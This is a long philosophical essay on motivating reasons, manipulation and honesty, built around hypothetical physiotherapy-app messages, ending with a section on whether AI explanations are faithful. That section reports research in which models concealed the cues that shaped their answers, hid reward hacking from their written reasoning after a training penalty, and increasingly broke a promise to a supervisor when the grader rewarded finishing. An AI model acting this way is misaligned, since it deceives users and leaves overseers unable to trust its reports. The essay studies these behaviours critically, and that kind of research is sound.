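Self-determination theorists say little about whether a reason must be true, though they do not recommend false ones. Vansteenkiste and colleagues name five conditions that affect how well a reason motivates, and truth is not one of them. The conditions are whether the reason is specific, which goals it appeals to, whether it is new to the listener, whether it comes with empathy and inviting language, and whether the listener thought of it herself. These researchers may take truth for granted, since teachers rarely need to invent a use for mathematics.

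The disagreement about wording is partly about duty. Kantian morality includes many things that a person must do. Deci and Ryan, however, predicted that people who tell themselves "I have to" or "I should" would act with less self-determination than people who think "I'd find it valuable to". The philosopher Richard Holton questions this in his 2009 lecture notes on the theory. He doubts that parents who feel they have to act for their child's sake feel any lack of self-determination. He suspects that the effect depends on where people think an obligation comes from. If he is right, a cellist need not feel pushed when her physiotherapist reminds her that she promised her quartet to be ready for a concert, because she made the promise herself.

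Under both standards the listener should have a say, but for different reasons. Vansteenkiste and colleagues advise teachers to give a reason only after students have shared their own view, so that it adds something the students didn't know and sounds informative. A Kantian would welcome the same conversation because the students may be right. If they convinced the teacher that an assignment was pointless and she dropped it, the Kantian would be entirely satisfied, but a researcher studying how far students had internalized the assignment would have nothing to measure.

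The economist Robert Sugden (2023), in *Self-realisation and usefulness*, observes that Deci and Ryan often write for people whose job is to get others to act, such as managers, teachers and coaches. These people have usually decided what the listener should do before the conversation starts. That doesn't make their reasons insincere, but it helps explain why research on rationales has focused more on how to give a reason well than on when a speaker should give up.

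### Messages A to D by both standards

| Message from the physiotherapy app | Likely effect on the user's motivation | Respect for the user |
|---|---|---|
| A, a bare instruction | Depends on whether she already sees the point of the exercises | No deception, but no reason for her to assess |
| B, a true reason with pressure | She may see the exercises as important but feel pushed | A good reason, spoiled by an appeal to guilt |
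| C, a true reason without pressure | The best chance that she will exercise willingly | Passes |
| D, a false reason without pressure | About the same as C while she believes it | Fails |

Message A contains no rationale, so it meets neither standard for giving one. That does not make it disrespectful, since a user who already knows what the exercises are for may want only a reminder.

Self-determination theorists and Kantians both object to message B, but they would edit it differently. If the operator deleted the sentence about the physiotherapist and kept "You must do your ten minutes of wrist exercises today", followed by the medical reason, a self-determination theorist would still object to "must". A Kantian would have little to object to, because "must" would now mean only that the exercises are necessary if the user wants her wrist to move properly again. Kant called such a command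 a hypothetical imperative, since it applies only to someone who wants the result.

Message C meets both standards, but whether it meets the Kantian one depends on facts that the user cannot see on her screen. The message tells her that the decision is hers. If the operator reported missed sessions to her insurer, which then raised her premium, that statement would be badly misleading. The message would then fail the Kantian standard, even though her motivation would stay the same until the higher bill arrived.

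The two standards disagree most clearly about message D, which contains an invented claim about fractures. The claim is specific, concerns her health and may well be news to her, and the message includes the same acknowledgement and offer of choice as C. Message D therefore does well on nearly every condition that Vansteenkiste and colleagues name, but a Kantian rejects it because the operator knows the claim is false.

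### What the listener experiences and what the speaker does

Self-determination theorists hold that a message's effect on motivation depends on how the listener understands it. Deci and Ryan use the term "functional significance" for the psychological meaning a person gives to an event such as a deadline, a reward or an explanation. The same deadline can feel like helpful structure to one student and a threat to another, and on this theory their motivation will differ accordingly.

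How researchers measure self-determination follows from this. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017) explain in *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship* that researchers ask whether people felt they had a choice, whether they acted willingly and without pressure, and whether they saw themselves as the origin of their action or as a pawn. All three questions concern the person's experience, and none uses an outside criterion such as the number of options she really had. A user who believed message D could therefore give the same answers as a user who had read message C.

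Sugden concludes that self-determination theory is about perceived self-determination, not self-determination itself. He does not consider this a defect, because scientists can study people's perceptions without settling whether anyone has free will. He also notes that Ryan and Deci accept that people can feel in control when they are not, as users of divining rods do. Psychologists have another good reason to limit the theory to perceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten a person's autonomy, but not on what distinguishes such influences from ordinary ones.

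Some philosophers define autonomy without reference to how a person feels. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, holds that a person is autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. By that definition, a user who cannot check the app's medical claims is less autonomous than one who can ask a doctor, even if both feel equally free.

The Kantian standard also concerns the relation between two people, particularly what the speaker is trying to do to the listener. If a user deletes message D without reading it, the message has no effect on her motivation for a psychologist to study, but the operator has still tried to deceive her.

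An honest message can meet the Kantian standard but fail the psychological one. A user might read message C, think about it and decide that a slightly stiff wrist bothers her less than ten minutes of boredom a day. This must be fairly common, since the average effects were modest even in experiments designed to make reasons work. A self-determination theorist would consider the message ineffective and might look for a reason closer to the user's own goals. A Kantian wouldn't object to giving her another true reason, but would also accept her refusal.

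Candour can reduce motivation. When a teacher admits that she is teaching a topic only because the curriculum requires it, Vansteenkiste and colleagues warn that students may feel misunderstood, left to their own devices and even controlled. A Kantian would give her credit for being frank about her actual reason. She could satisfy both standards by adding a true reason that matters to the students. If she could not think of one, the five conditions would not rule out inventing a reason.

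### Does the theory require honesty?

Self-determination theorists can reply that they care about the speaker's attitude too. Vansteenkiste and colleagues write that teachers often see a rationale as a tool for getting students to follow rules or comply with requests, and may then "come across as steering, preaching, and pressuring". A teacher who really wants to connect with her students and help them will be more careful about how and when she gives a reason.

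On this account, intention affects motivation because students may notice it and because it changes what the teacher does. But a good actor can hide his intentions, and a written message has no face or tone of voice to reveal them. A teacher can also learn good timing from a manual without caring about her students. And a speaker can be helpful without being honest. The operator behind message D might sincerely want users to recover, and have invented the claim about fractures to help them do so.

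There is evidence that perceived manipulation does harm. Deci and Ryan report that people lose interest in an activity more reliably when someone rewards them for doing it than when they get the reward whether they do it or not. Holton says this is because people see the first kind of reward as more of an attempt to manipulate them. Deci and Ryan say it is because the reward's controlling function is more noticeable. On both explanations, the harm depends on what people notice. The evidence therefore gives a speaker a reason to avoid seeming manipulative, which both an honest speaker and a skilled liar can do.

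Curren and Ryan (2020) offer a better reply in *Moral self-determination*. They argue that when someone acts on a deceptive claim, her action will not align with her own values and goals. It may feel autonomous at the time, but is "likely to be experienced as externally controlled after the fact". A theorist who accepts this can say that message D only appears to have the same effect as message C, and only until the user learns the truth.

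The prediction about her later feelings is plausible, but Curren and Ryan cite no experiment that tested it. Researchers could test it by telling participants, after a dull task, that the reason they had been given for doing it was invented, and then asking again how free they had felt. Some participants might not mind. A user who had regained movement in her wrist might even be grateful for the lie, but a Kantian would still say that the operator had wronged her.

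The claim about alignment is more ambitious because it does not depend on her finding out. It accounts well for lies that lead someone to do what she would otherwise have rejected. It accounts less well for message D, where the exercises don't serve the goal the operator mentioned but do serve another of her goals, moving her wrist freely. Her action fits her values even though her reason for it is false. Curren and Ryan could answer that self-determination has to be informed, since they say that moral rules against deception protect people's interest in "rational and informed self-determination". That would rule out message D. But the usual questionnaires do not measure how well informed a person is, so this answer adds a requirement that the experiments on rationales never tested.

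For motivation, then, honesty is prudent, because the listener may find out about a lie, but it is not strictly necessary.

### Attempts to join the theory to moral philosophy

Several writers have tried to connect self-determination theory more closely with ethics, and the two already share some vocabulary. In *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci call the opposite of autonomy "heteronomy", Kant's word for a will governed by something other than its own law.

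Arvanitis (2017), in *Autonomy and morality*, takes from Kant the idea that an act has no moral character if the person does it for something beyond the act itself, such as a reward. Kant explained this by appealing to a will outside the natural world, an idea that experimental psychologists cannot use. Arvanitis therefore drops the metaphysics and looks for the kind of motivation closest to what Kant described.

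The paper's example is a person who dives into the water where a man is drowning. Someone who dives in because he loves cold water is intrinsically motivated, which Kant would not count as moral because it is an inclination. Someone who wants a reward has external motivation, and someone who wants to prove his courage has introjected motivation. A rescuer who believes every life is valuable has identified with a moral norm, but he may have forgotten his own children, who would suffer if he drowned. A rescuer with integrated motivation has considered the danger and his family and still endorses the rescue. Arvanitis regards only this last rescue as fully moral by Kantian standards.

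Arvanitis then suggests that the supports from the dots-of-light experiment would also help people integrate moral norms. A parent would explain why a norm matters, acknowledge that it conflicts with what the child wants, and leave the child room to take responsibility. These are predictions, since Arvanitis says that self-determination researchers had studied behaviour in general and had not explicitly studied how moral norms develop.

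People who integrate bad norms are a problem for the proposal. A gang member, for example, might have reconciled violence with everything else he values. Arvanitis answers that psychological needs appear to be the same across cultures, so people everywhere should find it easier to integrate norms that support those needs, such as justice and solidarity. Violent norms would survive only through rewards, punishments and threats to self-esteem. Ryan and Deci similarly hold that malevolent crimes are "not typically" autonomously motivated. That wording allows exceptions, which a Kantian would condemn just as firmly. It is also unclear whether the needs rule out deception, since a company's policy of telling helpful lies frustrates nobody's sense of autonomy as long as it stays secret.

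Even if the proposal succeeds, it leaves out the part of Kant's ethics that matters most for giving reasons. Arvanitis is concerned with whether a person acts from the right motive. The Formula of Humanity also governs how a person treats others, so a speaker who lies to get a listener to do something can violate it even if the listener's motives for doing it are fully integrated.

Curren and Ryan get closer, because their account can apply to the speaker. They define moral motivation as both responding to moral reasons and valuing people for their own sake. To show that both matter, they use the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of a hospital patient who is pleased to see a friend and then realises that the friend came only out of duty. A physiotherapist who met their definition would care about her patient and recognise a reason not to lie to her. Message D would then fail, however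 well it worked, because of what it shows about its sender.

This is the most promising way to bring the two standards together, but the psychology does not supply the rule against lying. Curren and Ryan say that people with integrated motivation are virtuous only if the values they have integrated are "genuinely moral". Moral philosophers have to say which values those are, and self-determination theorists can then explain how people come to hold them. For instance, Curren and Ryan cite a 2011 study of junior high-school students in Israel, in which Roth and colleagues linked teachers' support for students' autonomy with less bullying.

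In a note, Curren and Ryan suggest a way to close this gap. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases morality on principles that people can justify to one another. Curren and Ryan think one could argue that what people can justify to others is the same as what they can justify to themselves. If so, the need for autonomy, which includes the need to act in ways one can endorse, would bring with it a need to be moral.

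The operator behind message D is a possible counterexample. He may tell himself that the lie is justified because it helps his users, though telling them so would spoil its effect. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2019), in *Consistency and moral integrity*, describe how people protect themselves from such conflicts. Someone may be a ruthless entrepreneur at work and a loving father at home, and feel no tension as long as he keeps the two apart. On their view he lacks moral integrity, which requires what Korsgaard calls reflective endorsement, reached by facing inconsistencies and resolving them. An operator who would be furious if a doctor lied to his daughter may well be avoiding a similar conflict. But another operator might have thought the matter through and be content for doctors to tell helpful lies to everyone, including him. A Kantian would still think this operator is wrong, even though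 he is consistent.

Critics also question the theory that these writers build on. Self-determination theorists hold that autonomy emerges from biological mechanisms yet has effects of its own. *Questioning Consilience and Autonomy in Self‐Determination Theory* (2023) argues that this combination leaves important questions unanswered. Kant's metaphysics was an attempt to answer such questions, so anyone who drops it, as Arvanitis does, needs another answer. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2023) are more optimistic in *Philosophical Perspectives on Autonomy in Self-Determination Theory*. They think the theory's broad conception of the self can show how running one's own life and governing oneself morally fit together.

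Sugden's objection is more relevant to paid advice. He argues that Deci and Ryan treat activities done for interest, fun or challenge as the model of self-determination, and so undervalue the satisfaction people take in being useful to one another, including when they are paid. Curren and Ryan can point to evidence that helping others is satisfying in its own right and meets all three psychological needs. But they add that it is less satisfying when people focus on what they will get in exchange, which is close to the view that Sugden rejects. On his account, a physiotherapist can charge for every session and still be glad to be useful to her patients, so her fee alone would not show that her reasons were insincere.

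## When a rationale aimed at compliance becomes manipulation

Every sentence in message E is true, but the operator of the physiotherapy app chose the reason about opening jars and turning keys because of the sessions it produced, and the message doesn't mention the operator's payments. Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book-length theory in 2025, and the Journal of Practical Ethics planned a 2026 issue in which each responds to the other. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of Cohen's book, raises the suspicion that no definition will work.

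An operator can want the user to exercise without manipulating them. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) points out in *Rethinking Manipulation* that someone who shouts "Hold the door!" also wants a particular result. A physiotherapist who did not care whether her patients exercised would be worse at her job without being any more respectful of them. The theories differ over which ways of pursuing compliance are manipulative.

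### Bypassing reason

Many philosophers have held that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities, which are the capacities to revise beliefs, compare options and act on one's judgement of what one has most reason to do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view and rejects it. The purest example of bypassing these capacities is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than their reputation suggests.

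Message E bypasses nothing. The user reads a sentence about jars, understands it and can weigh it against ten minutes of boredom.

But much ordinary manipulation doesn't bypass reason either. Gorin imagines a politician, Jones, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. His plan works only if they can reason that he shares their values and is therefore worth voting for. A defender of the dominant view can reply that Jones subverts their reasoning by leading them to believe something false.

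Some true statements also count as subversion. In another of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile and has already decided not to provide. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but he tells her that 10 per cent do not survive, and she decides it is too risky. Both statements give the same odds, so her decision depended on the wording.

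Message E would resemble the doctor's remark if users exercised because a stuck jar is easy to picture and so seemed more important to them than it is, but not if they exercised because they care about opening jars. The operator cannot tell which reason applies from the number of completed sessions.

### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The person being influenced is not consciously aware of it, and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. Their definition fits a common worry about online services, which hold a lot of information about users who know little about them.

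Whether message E is hidden influence depends on what must be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced. The user knows that the app is meant to get her to exercise, and she can see that the message points to a benefit. She doesn't know that the operator compared several reasons by their results or that it earns money from her sessions. Message E is therefore hidden influence if the way it was produced counts, and probably not otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Radim Belohrad's version, on which a hidden intention is enough. Message E would count on that version, since a user who knew about the payments might think harder about whether to go along.

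The main difficulty for the theory is that people can manipulate one another openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father, Mike, does not want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Janice may know what he is doing. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, recognises the strategy behind them, and starts to have doubts anyway.

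Defenders of the view that manipulation is hidden influence could classify open pressure as mild coercion. That is more plausible for Janice than for Zaire, whom nobody has threatened. Defenders could also say that hidden influence is only one kind of manipulation, but they would then need to explain what makes the other kinds manipulation.

Klenk's other objection is that, on this theory, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Policymakers might then train people to spot tricks without restricting those who use them. Klenk accepts that counting failed attempts as manipulation would avoid this problem, but Susser and colleagues use the word only for successful ones. The theory would also let the operator avoid the charge of manipulation by explaining its tests and payments clearly in the app, because its influence would no longer be hidden, even if it kept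 choosing reasons in the same way.

### Causing a mistake

On Noggle's earlier theory, as *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator intentionally moves someone's attitudes away from the norms and ideals that the manipulator himself accepts. A man who intentionally makes his friend angry is manipulating him if he thinks the anger is more than the situation deserves, but not if he sincerely thinks it is deserved. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) defines manipulation more simply as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. Because it includes processes, this definition can also cover the 90-year-old patient, who has no false belief about her chances but weighs them badly.

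Message E does not seem manipulative by this standard. The user's new belief is true, and wanting to open jars is reasonable. But she could still mistake the message for disinterested advice. Another user, who assumes that every app makes money from her somehow, would not make that mistake. The theory seems to imply that the same message could manipulate the first user but not the second.

Klenk's counterexample involves automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps whichever gets better results. A shop owner who wants an effective website might switch this on and end up with a page that wears customers down when they try to cancel. The page seems manipulative, although nobody intended to trick anyone. A defender of Noggle could drop the requirement of intention and ask only whether the page works through customers' mistakes. This test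 would count the cancellation page as manipulative, but not software that picks a true reason which users understand and weigh correctly. Critics of message E think something may be wrong even then.

### Good arguments used by manipulators

Gorin builds on the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that this doesn't follow, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best.

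In two of Gorin's cases, people act on good reasons that a speaker has given them, yet Gorin thinks the speaker is manipulative. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She has experts find out which policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins, then pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. We can suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons for their choice.

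The operator resembles Green, since both use research on their audience to choose which true things to say. But Green and the liar also have secret plans, and these may explain most of our disapproval. Suppose Green had said at every rally that she cared only about emissions, explained what she would do about them, and promised to deliver the popular policies as well. Her voters could hardly complain of manipulation, even though she would have chosen those policies for the same reason as before.

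Gorin could accept this. Klenk quotes another of Gorin's papers, which describes a norm against hiding intentions relevant to the other person's interests. The operator violates that norm, because the payments affect how far a user should rely on its encouragement. This complaint about message E applies even if she made no error about jars.

### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk turns Gorin's observation into a definition. Manipulation, on his account, is influence that aims at a particular effect, where the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain why the influencer chose that means. A typical manipulator would have used the same means even if it had revealed no reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar intends to communicate something false, whereas a bullshitter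 doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence but later changed the word to "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care.

On this view, message E is manipulative because the operator chose it for the sessions it produced. The operator tested only true reasons, however, which complicates the judgment. A concern with reasons explains part of its choice if it excluded false ones because it wanted users to understand their treatment, but not if it did so because a regulator might fine it. In either case, the operator did not consider what this user most needed to know when it chose among the true reasons.

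Klenk's definition of manipulation does not require an intention. Theorists of manipulation generally want to exclude accidental influence, such as a very tall person frightening people without meaning to. Klenk argues that a function, like an intention, can make an influence non-accidental. A web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers from leaving, and that function explains the page's design, whatever any individual employee had in mind. A video site's recommender system likewise has the function of keeping people watching.

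The same reasoning applies if no person chose message E. A program could generate hundreds of messages, send them to users and keep those that led to the most sessions. Engineers could investigate why message E was kept, and would find that it got people to exercise. They wouldn't need to know whether the program had beliefs or intentions.

The theory may be too broad. Klenk admits that it would count many ordinary sales as manipulative, because sellers do not aim to reveal reasons to buyers, and that it might count all generative AI too. On sales, he replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents, for example, often steer small children without appealing to reasons the children are too young to grasp. Gorin also allows harmless manipulation, as when a doctor words a choice so that a severely depressed patient can make the decision she would endorse when well. Buss defends some of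 the illusions of courtship.

The drawback of this reply is that calling message E manipulative is no longer a criticism. A better answer for generative AI is that a system's function can include revealing reasons. If a company tuned a system to give users information relevant to their decisions, and would withdraw it if it stopped doing so, that aim would help explain what the system wrote.

Message E still deserves mild criticism. The user is an adult who can weigh reasons, but the operator chose which reason to give her without considering how much it mattered to her, and didn't disclose an interest she would want to know about. But she loses only ten minutes, and her wrist benefits. A similar message about surgery or a loan would be much more serious.

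### Choosing among three true reasons

The operator cannot justify every method of choosing a reason by saying that a short message has room for only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle attempts to steer people's choices. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into one another, but that would not excuse a man who deliberately bumped a rival for a job out of the door just before it closed.

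Suppose the user plays the cello. When she installed the app, she answered questions about what she wanted to do with her wrist, and the operator used her answers to score three true reasons for doing the exercises by their relevance to her. The operator also has data on how often similar users do the exercises after reading each reason. The figures are invented.

| What the exercises do | Relevance to this user (0–10) | Similar users who complete the session |
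|---|---|---|
| Restore the movement she needs for the cello | 9 | 48% |
| Prevent lasting stiffness | 7 | 55% |
| Make it easier to open jars and turn keys | 4 | 60% |

A program that chooses the reason most relevant to her tells her about the cello, while one that chooses the reason most likely to make her comply tells her about jars. Over 100 evenings, the jars message would lead to about 60 sessions and the cello message to about 48. The 12 extra sessions earn the operator money, but they also exercise her wrist. If only the number of sessions mattered, she would be better off with the less relevant reason.

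She loses information that she needs for her decision. Suppose she will be able to open jars after three weeks of exercises but needs ten weeks before she can play the cello. If she stops when she gets the benefit she has read about, the jars message leads to about 13 sessions (60 per cent of 21 evenings) and the cello message to about 34 (48 per cent of 70). A two-week test would have favoured the jars message and would not have shown this difference. She might also sensibly decide that opening jars is not worth the trouble, and give up the exercises without having considered the cello.

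Completion rates are some evidence of what people care about, and the operator could argue that they may be better evidence than a questionnaire. Her relevance scores could certainly be wrong. But people also do exercises because a message is new or vivid, or makes them feel guilty, and the dots-of-light experiment showed that people can persist at a task without valuing it. The rates are also averages across users, whereas this user has told the app about her cello.

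As a compromise, the program could set a minimum relevance of 6 and then choose whichever remaining reason works best. It would tell her about stiffness, and she would do 5 fewer sessions in every 100 than with the jars message. It is unclear whether this counts as manipulation under Klenk's definition, because the aim of revealing reasons explains the minimum but not the final choice. The compromise still seems acceptable, since a good physiotherapist does much the same when she thinks of several facts a patient ought to know and starts with the one most likely to get him moving.

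### When both methods choose the same reason

Another user lives alone and has told the app that opening jars is her biggest problem. For her, the jars message scores 9 for relevance and still has the highest completion rate. Either program would send her the same words at the same time of day.

The second user gets the reason she ought to get and has little to complain about this evening, so the method may seem to matter no longer. She is like the customers in Kant's *Groundwork* whose shopkeeper charges everyone the same price because honesty is good for business. Kant denies that this honesty has moral worth, but the customers do get a fair price.

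Klenk would say that she could still complain about how she came to hold her belief. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. If she had been, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have objected to Iago's methods. The comparison is harsh on the operator, because Iago wanted to ruin Othello and planted false clues.

The coincidence matters more for what the second user can expect next. If the operator finds that a line about disappointing her physiotherapist gets 63 per cent of users to exercise, a program that chooses by compliance will switch to it, but one that chooses by relevance will not. Suppose the two methods agree for 80 of every 100 users. The program that chooses by compliance gives the other 20 a less relevant reason, and none of the 100 can tell from her screen which group she is in. The coincidence therefore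 removes most of the harm to the second user but doesn't make the operator's policy trustworthy. A company that keeps both scores could easily check how often the two methods disagree.

### Three tests and where they fail

One test for manipulation, which follows from Klenk's definition, is whether the speaker would still give the reason if it were false or irrelevant. Klenk applies a version of this test to the reminders in Headspace, a meditation app, asking whether the designers would have chosen them even if they revealed no reason to be mindful. If so, the reminders are manipulative. (The paper gives "no" as the answer that indicates manipulation, but its definition requires "yes".) Researchers can run the test directly on software by adding an irrelevant reason with a high completion rate to the program's list and seeing whether the program picks it.

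Some manipulators can pass this test. The doctor with the 90-year-old patient might never state a false mortality rate, and Gorin's liar avoids falsehoods for two months because one slip would spoil his plan. Innocent speakers can also fail it, as when a clinic gives everyone the same leaflet and half of it is irrelevant to some patients.

**Could the speaker disclose why she chose this reason?** This test applies the Kantian condition about purpose to the choice of a reason. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) includes a similar "sunlight test". The operator could try the test by adding a line to message E and seeing whether fewer users completed their sessions: "We chose this reason because it gets the most people to exercise, and we earn money when you do."

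Open manipulation passes this test, since Mike could explain what he was doing and Janice might still cancel her trip. Tact can fail it, as when a physiotherapist talks about jars to a discouraged cellist because she thinks he cannot yet bear to hear about concerts, and telling him so would defeat the purpose. A company can also choose its disclosures for their effect on users, so passing the test once does not prove good faith.

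**Would the speaker mention a strong reason against?** Breakey gives the example of Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna sincerely believes that her position is correct. She deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. Breakey argues that it wrongs Bob because Anna presents herself as an honest guide while deciding for him which evidence he may weigh. The operator would be doing the same if most wrists like the user's recovered fully within a year without exercises, and it kept this from her because it thought she would be put off.

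Breakey allows several exceptions. Speakers may give only their most important points when time is short, and may leave out what the listener already knows. Lawyers and salespeople may argue for one side because listeners expect them to. Doctors are harder to classify, because patients may expect them both to recommend a treatment and to disclose everything relevant to consent, and a physiotherapy app is in a similar position. The test also doesn't cover how a speaker chose among the reasons in favour, so if there is no strong reason against the exercises, the operator passes without changing anything.

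A lack of space excuses an omission from a single notification. Breakey points out that this excuse no longer applies when a speaker communicates repeatedly. An app that sends its user a notification every evening for ten weeks has 70 opportunities to include what it left out.

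## Whether an AI's stated reason is the reason behind its advice

Kantian accounts of reason-giving assume a speaker who can mean what she says. The borrower knows he won't repay the loan, and a physiotherapist usually knows roughly why she recommends an exercise. A language model that writes the app's messages might recommend wrist exercises "because you want to play the cello again". The exercises may well help with the cello, even if that goal had no influence on the recommendation.

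### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is to follow a given text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process produces both advice and explanations. If the model advises a user to exercise at seven o'clock and she asks why, it receives the conversation so far, ending with her question, and continues it. It has no record in words of why the earlier calculation produced that advice.

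Developers train these models on human writing that includes many recommendations followed by sensible reasons, so a model can write a sensible reason for almost any recommendation. Suppose an operator gives the model a hidden instruction to favour evening sessions because they earn a higher payment. If asked why it suggested seven o'clock, the model might write that muscles are warmer in the evening. That could be true, but the model could have written the same sentence without any instruction about payments.

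Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model processes it while writing the answer, but it can also leave out whatever influenced the answer most. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

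A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. An explanation can be true without being faithful, and the remark about warm muscles may be an example.

### Planting an influence and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the hint is present, the hint very probably caused the switch, and researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

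In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long outdated, would mention cues that influenced their answers. In one version, the researchers gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer. The models often followed these cues to wrong answers, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and wrote plausible arguments for those answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

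Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hints they had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* puts the rate of faithful reasoning in that study as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint.

Newer results suggest that how often a model acknowledges an influence depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared several families of reasoning models and found that all of them acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The models' working also showed awareness of hints that their visible answers left out. Most users of an advice app would see only the answer, so they would get the less informative text.

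The exact rates are uncertain. When *Lie to Me* used another language model as the judge, 69.7 per cent of the explanations counted as faithful, but a method based partly on matching key phrases gave 82.6 per cent. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for sycophancy, where a model goes along with an opinion in the prompt. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether "as you suggest" admits an influence or is merely polite. Researchers most need to measure sycophancy well because a model that gives personal advice constantly reads its users' opinions.

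### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Developers might hope to improve a model's reasoning by penalising bad reasoning in its written text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for reward hacking also acted on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

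Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

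If shortcuts rose by the same proportion as those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the later 126, so openly mentioned shortcuts fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had more than halved, although it had increased.

This was one small training run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The operator of the physiotherapy app could make the same mistake by penalising every explanation that mentions its payments. The model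 might learn to stop mentioning the payments even though they still influenced its advice.

Written reasoning may become less informative for other reasons. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps.

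### When the aim is the grader's approval

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader (often a program) scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader scores highly behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

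Researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice doesn't affect how the code works, so if each copy used the style it had learned the grader liked, the researchers could infer that the grader's approval was guiding it.

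The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with another party's, because in early trials with only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model might then have used single quotation marks to please its users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model could recognise that as a test and behave accordingly.

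Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, though the rise was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

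The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
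|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

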